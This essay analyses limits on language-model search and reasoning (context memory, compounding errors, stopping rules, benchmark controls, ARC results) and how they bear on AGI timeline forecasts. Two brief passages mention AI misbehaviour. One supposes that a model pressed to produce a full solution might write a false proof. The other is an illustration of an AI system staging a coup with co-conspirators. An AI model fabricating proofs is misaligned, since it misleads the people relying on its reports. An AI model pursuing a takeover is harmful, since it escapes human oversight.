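The context would fill up during the fourth level, before the model had written any reasoning about the states. Shortening each record to ten tokens would let the model finish that level but not the next.

Depth-first search uses far fewer tokens, since a path of 100 states takes only 30,000. But it can repeat work unless the model also records visited states, and repeated states are hard to recognise in proofs. For example, "n² + n is even" and "n(n + 1) is even" are the same statement, but searching old notes for the exact text would miss the match.

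External storage removes the limit on space, but the model still has to find the right record when it needs it. Keeping its earlier reasoning helped GPT-6 Astra a great deal on ARC-AGI-3, but the Qwen3 models often misjudged their own records of visited states.

More storage doesn't always help. The agent that Adamczewski and Bloom used had persistent memory, a to-do list and the ability to delegate work to copies of itself. On OEIS Open, an earlier benchmark of 492 conjectures about number sequences, that kind of agent solved no larger a share than a basic agent with minimal tools. Memory may not have limited the models there, or they may have used it poorly.

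Every searcher eventually runs out of memory, but language models do so much sooner than ordinary programs because their records of the search take up the same space as their reasoning. They can also misread those records. Larger contexts have helped, but with ten moves per state, a context ten times as large holds only one more level of the search. Tools that store the search outside the model have raised this limit further.

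### Small mistakes in long solutions

As with the Tower of Hanoi, a model that is 99% accurate at each step has only a 37% chance (0.99^100) of completing 100 steps without a mistake. People sometimes use this calculation to argue that language models can never reason reliably for long.

The argument assumes that the model never notices a mistake. Suppose instead that a checker examines each step and the model redoes any step that fails. If the checker catches a share c of the wrong steps and never rejects a right one, the accuracy of the accepted steps is

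0.99 ÷ (0.99 + 0.01 × (1 − c)).

| Share of mistakes caught | 100 steps without a mistake | 1,000 steps without a mistake |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 50% | 60% | 0.6% |
| 90% | 90% | 36% |
| 99% | 99% | 90% |

Redoing steps takes little extra work, since only about one step in 100 needs it. Catching enough of the mistakes is harder. Lean catches every illegal step in a formal proof, which helps to explain how Astra could work on conjecture 1 for 84 hours in one attempt and finish with a valid disproof. According to Mint, OpenAI's model spent even longer on Navier–Stokes, taking 88 hours to develop the solution and 17 more to formalise and verify it.

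The simple calculation also assumes that each step is equally likely to go wrong. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*. They gave models a dictionary that assigned a number to each word, then told them at every turn which words to look up and add to a running total. The test measured only how long the models could carry out instructions, because they didn't have to plan anything or know any facts.

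Larger models kept the total correct for many more turns, even when smaller ones made no mistakes on the first turn. Small improvements in accuracy per step greatly increase the number of steps a model can complete. A model that is 99% accurate per step has an even chance of completing about 69 steps without a mistake, and at 99.9% this rises to about 693.

Accuracy per step also fell as the task went on, partly because a model was more likely to make a mistake when its context contained its own earlier mistakes. Making the models larger didn't fix this, but letting them reason in writing before they answered largely did. GPT-5 could carry out more than 1,000 steps in a single turn when it reasoned first. For models that don't reason first, the effect of earlier mistakes suggests deleting a wrong step from the context instead of leaving it in and adding a correction.

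People also accumulate mistakes over a long calculation, while ordinary programs make almost none. The tendency for visible errors to cause new ones seems more specific to language models. Of the five limits, this is the only one that scale, training and tools have all clearly eased. It remains serious in informal work, where a model may have no better check than its own judgement.

### When to give up on a branch

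A branch of a proof search can continue forever, and because the general problem is undecidable, no rule can always determine whether continuing will finish it. The solver therefore needs a limit on how much computation it uses on a branch before trying something else.

Astra's six disproofs of conjecture 74 cost $47, $84, $150, $183, $218 and $271. We can use these figures to estimate the effect of stricter spending limits, assuming Astra would have worked the same way under each.

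| Spending limit per attempt | Attempts that would have succeeded | Total spending per solution |
|---|---|---|
| $50 | 1 of 6 | $297 |
| $100 | 2 of 6 | $266 |
| $200 | 4 of 6 | $216 |
| $300 | 6 of 6 | $159 |

Stopping early and starting again on this conjecture would have wasted money. The two disproofs of conjecture 1 cost even more, and a $300 limit would have prevented both. But a lower limit would have saved money on the 63 conjectures that Astra never solved, without losing any solutions, and there was no way to tell beforehand which conjectures those would be.

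A solver also has to divide its effort between proving a conjecture and disproving it. If it alternates between two complete searches, one will eventually succeed as long as a proof or disproof exists. Some statements have neither because they are independent of Lean's axioms. Both searches would then run forever, and Adamczewski and Bloom acknowledge that their benchmark could contain such a conjecture.

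In their main run, the software understated Astra's spending. OpenAI hadn't published Astra's prices yet, so the software used the rates for GPT-5.6 Sol, which were about half as much. When Astra had spent $300, its display showed about $140 remaining. The researchers later discounted any solution that had cost more than $300, including one of conjecture 1, but Astra might have paced its search differently if the display had shown its true remaining budget.

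Models have become better at reporting that they can't solve a problem, at least in some cases. In 2025, an experimental OpenAI model responded "no answer" to the hardest problem at the International Mathematical Olympiad. A Stanford mathematician had also been sending OpenAI the same unsolved problem with each new reasoning model, and the experimental model was the first to report that it couldn't solve it, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI’s math breakthrough might also mean AI is getting better*. Both accounts come from Noam Brown of OpenAI.

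A model can also learn to give up too soon, as the reasoning models in the Apple study may have done when they wrote less on the hardest puzzles. OpenAI seems to have guarded against this in its October evaluation. *New Math from OpenAI* (Zvi, 2026) reports that the prompt told the model to produce a full solution even if the problem was open. Such an instruction may keep a model working on a problem it can solve, but it could also encourage the model to write a false proof when it can't find a real one.

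No searcher has a perfect stopping rule, so this limit isn't particular to language models. An outer program can enforce a budget and return to a postponed branch later, so that one endless branch doesn't use up the whole budget. Training can also make a model better at recognizing when an approach has failed. But choosing which branch to spend the next $100 on still requires judging unfinished work, so better stopping decisions depend largely on better evaluation.

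## What would a gap in search ability show?

GPT-6 Astra failed to solve most of the 68 Erdős conjectures, and we can't tell how many of those failures were due to poor search. Simpler tests are hard to interpret for the same reason. When a model succeeds in one condition and fails in another, it may be relying on patterns it learned from similar problems, searching only up to some limit, losing track of information, or struggling with a badly worded question. To tell these explanations apart, an experimenter has to change something that would affect the results differently depending on which explanation is right.

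### Renamed puzzles

A model that solves a puzzle in plain words but fails when random strings replace the names seems to depend on familiar text. However, random names also make each move harder to work out. Suppose a plan has 30 moves and renaming lowers the model's accuracy per move from 99.9% to 98%. The share of correct plans falls from 97% to 55%, even if the model explores as well as before.

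As a control, an experimenter can ask about single moves in both wordings, such as what is true after the robot puts block A on block B. If accuracy falls on these questions too, the model has trouble applying the renamed rules, and the test is weak evidence about search. An experimenter can also keep the plain names and change the rules. If each pour in a jug puzzle moves at most 2 litres, the usual solution may fail, but a solver that searches needs only a new successor function.

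In *LLM Generality is a Timeline Crux*, eggsyntax suggested repeating the Blocks World tests with new names that still fit how English works. Success on renamed problems is easier to interpret than failure. When researchers used freshly generated random strings as names, o1-preview still solved over a third of the problems, so it can't have memorised the text, though it may have recognised the structure.

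### Longer searches

Every solver with a finite budget fails when the lookahead is long enough, so a collapse alone doesn't show that a model isn't searching. A better test is to keep the problems the same and change how much the model may write. With two choices at each step, an exhaustive search needs about twice as much work for each extra step of lookahead, so sixteen times the budget should extend its limit by about four steps. If the model's limit doesn't move, the model isn't using the extra budget to explore. If the limit rises when the model can look up edges instead of remembering them, memory was part of what limited it.

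Petty et al. (2026) give models a grammar and ask whether its rules can produce a given string of symbols. Most models did well with small grammars and short strings, but with larger grammars even o3 scored close to chance. The models' written reasoning didn't get longer in the way the correct strategy requires, and they often fell back on faulty rules of thumb. This is evidence that the models, at least those of 2025, didn't fail because a sound search ran out of room.

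### Knowing, exploring and acting

Some models can state a rule but don't use it. The sliding puzzle in *Surprising LLM reasoning failures make me think we still need qualitative breakthroughs* was one example, and the post has another from fiction. The author set a story in a world where people live for centuries and made one character explicitly young. Claude still gave this character "decades" or "centuries" of experience, in one case about 1,000 tokens after the text mentioned their age.

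The character's age was well within the text Claude could read, so its reading limit doesn't explain the mistake. The author thinks Claude followed a familiar pattern instead of using what it knew. One could check this by stopping the model just before the mistake and asking for the character's age or, in a puzzle, the legal moves. If it answers correctly and then gets the next line wrong, it had the information but didn't apply it. People also fail to apply what they know. For example, the author planned to pass the time during a power cut by playing a video game.

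A model may also explore a line of moves in writing and then ignore it, as the four-in-a-row players seemed to do. Even when writing improves the answer, the words themselves may not be the reason. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) describes an experiment by the laboratory of Subbarao Kambhampati, a planning researcher at Arizona State University. The team replaced a model's correct written steps with incorrect or irrelevant ones, and its performance on a formal reasoning task didn't get worse. Another group found that strings of dots could work in place of readable steps. A position paper from Kambhampati's group, *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!* (2025), objects to treating a model's intermediate text as a record of thought.

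Dots make a useful control because they let the network do more computation but can't carry a result from one pass to the next. According to the theory in the third section, they shouldn't be enough for a search with many steps that each depend on the last. If a model solves such a problem with its own trace but not with dots, something in the trace's text matters. The experimenter can then change one intermediate result in the trace and see whether the answer changes with it.

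### Adding one tool at a time

A model that succeeds only with tools may have lacked memory, accuracy or a way to explore. An experimenter could find out which by adding tools separately. In the jug puzzle, these could be:

- a notebook that saves text and computes nothing
- a simulator that returns the result of one move
- a solver that returns a finished plan

If the notebook is enough, the model was probably losing track of states. If it needs the simulator, it was getting moves wrong. If it has both but still needs the solver, it probably couldn't explore well enough by itself.

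According to The Decoder, François Chollet argues that a general intelligence shouldn't need task-specific guidance from people. That standard allows a notebook, which helps equally with any problem, but not a strategy that someone has written for one game.

### People fail these tests too

A commenter on *LLMs Look Increasingly Like General Reasoners* (2024), a follow-up post by eggsyntax, pointed out that many psychology experiments would lead us to doubt whether people can reason. In the Wason task, people see four cards showing A, K, 4 and 7, each with a letter on one side and a number on the other. They must choose which cards to turn over to test the rule that every card with a vowel has an even number on its back. The answer is A and 7, but most people choose A alone or A and 4.

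Most people do much better when the rule is that anyone drinking beer must be an adult, although the logic is the same. So people also show a gap between plain and obfuscated wording, and nobody concludes that they can't reason at all. The commenter also noted that participants in such studies usually had little reason to think hard, so the results mostly measure first impressions. A fair comparison would pair those results with a model's answers without written reasoning, and pair a model that writes out its steps with a person who has time and paper.

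The human results on ARC-AGI-3 don't quite meet this standard. ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public, who had no scratch pad or code interpreter, whereas Astra could keep notes, which favours the model in any comparison of memory. But human failure doesn't excuse a model's failure, because someone who gets the card task wrong can usually learn the principle in a minute and then apply it elsewhere.

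### Chollet and the ARC puzzles

Chollet thinks novelty is the real test of intelligence. He designed ARC, a set of puzzles that each show a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver has to find the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, such as recolouring the largest shape, and then apply it to a new grid. Since the rules vary from puzzle to puzzle, the solver has to search a space of possible rules that nobody could list.

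| System | Date | Benchmark | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2024 | ARC-AGI-1 | 9% |
| o1-preview | September 2024 | ARC-AGI-1 | 21.2% |
| o3 (preview version) | December 2024 | ARC-AGI-1 | 75.7%, or 87.5% with far more computation |
| best competition entry | 2025 | ARC-AGI-2 | 24.03% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July 2026 | ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 | above 90% on both |

ARC Prize (2025) reports the competition score, and the blogger Alberto reports the GPT-5.6 scores in *OpenAI GPT-5.6*. The scores come from different sets of puzzles, some public and some private, so small differences between them mean little. But the overall rise is too large to be explained by differences between the puzzle sets.

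Chollet has interpreted such gains cautiously. In a January 2025 comment quoted on Willison's weblog, he wrote that passing ARC-AGI-1 shows "non-zero fluid intelligence", or some ability to handle unfamiliar problems, but reveals little about how close a system is to a person. Later that year, in *Benchmarking Agentic Intelligence*, Chollet (2025) argued that large-scale pretraining had stopped improving true generalisation. In a March 2026 interview with Fast Company Middle East, *A top AI researcher explains the limitations of current models*, he said that models have more knowledge than people but "very low ability to recombine that knowledge" when they meet something new.

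He also said in that interview what it would take to solve ARC-AGI-3 "the right way", without brute force or training on millions of games. He expected even a perfect score achieved this way to show the right ingredients at a very small scale, not human-level intelligence. But he said a rapid rise in scores would be real progress, according to Semafor's *AI research foundation releases test that will warn when AGI arrives*. After Astra's results in September, he said progress was twice as fast as he had predicted and brought forward his forecast for artificial general intelligence (AGI), according to Pixel Magazine's *GPT-6 Astra baralha benchmarks, mas acelera previsão de AGI* (2026). AGI roughly means a system that can do most intellectual work as well as people can.

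One objection is that Chollet's test can only count against language models. In 2024, he doubted that one would reach 80% on ARC within a year, but added that if it did, "you would also have to look at how this was achieved". In a comment, eggsyntax complained that if low scores are evidence that models can't handle novelty, high scores should be evidence that they can. The complaint is fair when someone adds conditions after seeing a result, but Chollet stated his for ARC-AGI-3 beforehand, and he changed his forecast when the scores rose. Outsiders can't check whether Astra met his conditions, because OpenAI hasn't published its training data.

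### Approximate retrieval

Kambhampati agrees that current systems achieve a great deal, but disagrees about how. The summary of his earlier paper *Can LLMs Reason and Plan?* describes his view that models do "universal approximate retrieval", piecing together an answer from similar material in their training data. Since that answer may be wrong, he wants an outside program to check it, as in LLM-Modulo.

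Reasoning models complicate this picture because many of them work without an outside checker. Kambhampati says developers moved the checker into training, according to the notes for *Reasoning Models and Planning*, a 2026 podcast interview. Training on checked answers makes a model more likely to retrieve one that would pass. He told Quanta Magazine in July 2026 that what models do lies between pattern matching and reasoning, but closer to pattern matching. On this account, the written steps work like mumbling to jog your memory. He also thinks models can follow steps only up to an "inference horizon" set by their training, and that the Apple researchers' puzzles revealed this limit.

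Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI replied that Apple's results came from a training quirk that models since GPT-5.5 don't have. He gave no new test results but said it would be interesting to revisit the experiments. He also denied that OpenAI's model needed a proof checker when it solved the unit distance problem, a famous question in geometry, in May 2026. OpenAI released only a rewritten summary of the model's reasoning, so the success doesn't show how the model found the proof.

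Retrieval could supply the pieces of a solution even for an open problem, but something has to choose pieces that fit together and reject those that don't, which is much of what we mean by search. The two accounts therefore differ only if Kambhampati's predicts that performance falls as problems become less like the training data, even when they need the same amount of search. Researchers could test that on a model with public training data. According to Quanta, every researcher it interviewed accepted that failures on some reasoning tasks may not carry over to the newest commercial models.

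Tal Linzen, who co-wrote the grammar study, cares most about whether a system applies an algorithm reliably, whatever we call it. Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute wants a system to reach the right answer for the right reason, so that people can trust it when its answers are hard to check. How a model reached a formally checked proof therefore matters less than how it reached a medical recommendation.

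### Is it only unreliability?

According to eggsyntax's 2024 post, Sholto Douglas and Trenton Bricken had a simpler explanation, that the failures come from small mistakes adding up and better reliability alone would fix them. With a 5% error rate per step, for example, a model completes a 15-step task only 46% of the time. *Unsolved research problems on the road to AGI* reports that Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, compared language models with self-driving cars, which seem able to do everything but aren't yet dependable.

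Repeated attempts can test this explanation. A model with a 46% chance of success on each attempt would fail five independent attempts in a row less than 5% of the time, while a model that lacks a necessary idea would fail all five nearly every time. Astra's all-or-nothing results on the Erdős conjectures fit a missing idea better than random slips. The mistakes Qwen3 models made in recording visited states fit unreliability.

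eggsyntax came to favour the second kind of explanation. *Numberwang*, a pilot study from January 2025, tested whether models could do scientific research in an invented toy domain. A later overview, *General Reasoning in LLMs*, says that a larger experiment found they could, though unreliably. It expects reliability to keep improving, citing research by METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do.

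The forum post *A Bear Case* predicts that this improvement will mostly stop where answers are hard to check. Progress in mathematics and programming can't refute that prediction, because developers can check answers automatically in both. A better test would be a task whose answers experts can judge, though slowly, and programs can't, with examples the developers haven't seen.

The post about surprising failures takes the stricter position that later success on the same examples would be no evidence at all, because developers could train models on those examples. This precaution is reasonable for individual puzzles, but without a replacement test, no result could count against the claim. An experimenter could describe a type of task in advance, keep the examples secret, and generate new ones for each model.

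### Five forecasts and their outcomes

In June 2024, eggsyntax gave probabilities for five outcomes, then revised them that November after o1-preview's results. The 85% mark was ARC's grand-prize threshold.

| Forecast | June 2024 | November 2024 | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| models keep improving at Blocks World and ARC as they scale | 75% | 100% | happened |
| models on their own reach 85% on ARC before hybrid systems do | 10% | 20% | arguably happened |
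| the GPT-5 or Claude 4 generation can reach 85% with Python and a loop | 60% | 75% | very probably true |
| the GPT-6 or Claude 5 generation can do so | 75% | about 90% | almost certainly true |
| current methods, with tools, become able to do original AI research | 65% | 80% | disputed |

Even the forecast that eggsyntax declared settled has an unclear condition. o1-preview improved through extra training and longer written reasoning, not necessarily because it was a bigger model. eggsyntax acknowledged that o1-preview used much more computation per answer, but thought this hardly mattered to whether models can reason at all.

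The forecast about models on their own is harder to resolve. In a hybrid system, a person writes code that has a language model propose programs and then tests them. The best entry in ARC's 2024 competition reached 55.5%. That December, o3 scored 87.5%, a month after eggsyntax had put the chance of the forecast outcome at 20%. But o3 exceeded the open leaderboard's spending limit to reach that score, and it scored 75.7% within the limit. OpenAI had also trained it on some of ARC's public practice puzzles. The forecast outcome occurred if the higher score counts, but it remains unresolved under a strict reading of the leaderboard's rules.

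GPT-5.6 passed the mark without the Python loop, so it very probably could with one too. What counts as a generation is still in doubt, because eggsyntax assumed an increase in computation like the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4, and outsiders can't verify that for these models. There was also a limit of 10,000 model calls per puzzle, but a single capable model is unlikely to need that many.

eggsyntax admitted having no real way of deciding the forecast about AI research and refused to bet at 65% in either direction. Models already contribute to AI research, but "original" could mean one useful idea or a whole project without human help. The later overview gives 85% for language models contributing meaningfully to AI research and 80% for AGI, if progress continues as expected. That condition excludes several ways the forecast could fail, such as running out of data or computing power.

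### From a gap to longer timelines

eggsyntax called generality a crux because it affects *timelines*, or forecasts of when AGI will arrive. We can write out the argument as five premises, although the original post leaves the last mostly implicit.

1. Language models can't do some kind of reasoning.
2. Making them larger won't fix this soon.
3. Tools and surrounding programs won't get round it.
4. AGI needs that kind of reasoning.
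5. The missing breakthrough will take a long time.

A gap in test scores only partly supports premise 1, because it concerns particular models under particular conditions. To support the premise, the gap has to remain under the controls above and persist in newer models. Most of the gaps that eggsyntax cited in 2024, including those on obfuscated Blocks World and ARC, did not persist.

Premise 2 may have been right about how large an advance was needed but a poor guide to when it would come. o1-preview appeared less than three months after the first post, and much of its advantage came from learning to reason in writing. If that counts as a breakthrough, eggsyntax's sceptical argument was right that one was needed.

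Tools weaken premise 3 most when one call can do a lot of computation. For example, a model can write one search program that examines a million states. eggsyntax worried about tasks that need a tool at every step, because the model has to describe each request, wait and read the result. The post compares this to a computer that keeps moving data between fast memory and a slow disk. Planning a research project could be such a task if each choice needs a new judgement that no program can make.

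The post illustrates premise 4 with an AI system that can't stage a coup because it can't schedule a meeting with its co-conspirators. But a system might be able to schedule meetings with a calendar program and still fail at lookahead 500. Much valuable work follows known procedures and provides feedback along the way, so a limit on deep search could matter little there. It would matter more in research, and recent evidence about AI research is mixed.

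In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) cite a METR estimate that Anthropic is making progress about twice as fast as it used to, with perhaps 80% of the acceleration due to AI. They now think AI will probably outperform the best human researchers in 2027, unless companies deliberately slow down. By their definition, this means a company would rather have only its AI researchers than the best human team without AI.

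*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares such forecasts with data on real work inside OpenAI and Google. It looks at the longest tasks, measured in human working time, that models complete 80% of the time. Estimates based on benchmarks were 33 times too long for OpenAI's tasks and 41 times too long for Google's. Both accounts could be accurate, because AI can speed up a team without finishing long projects alone. But given Naam's figures, it is risky to infer from a benchmark how much of a researcher's job a model can do. The figures don't show that search is the obstacle, since real work also involves unclear goals and missing information.

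Commenters on the 2024 post challenged premise 5. One argued that a missing ingredient makes timelines more uncertain rather than just longer, because whoever finds it might get powerful results from smaller systems. Another expected existing language models to help find a better architecture, which would then find an even better one. A gap would justify much longer timelines only if it also blocked that kind of research.
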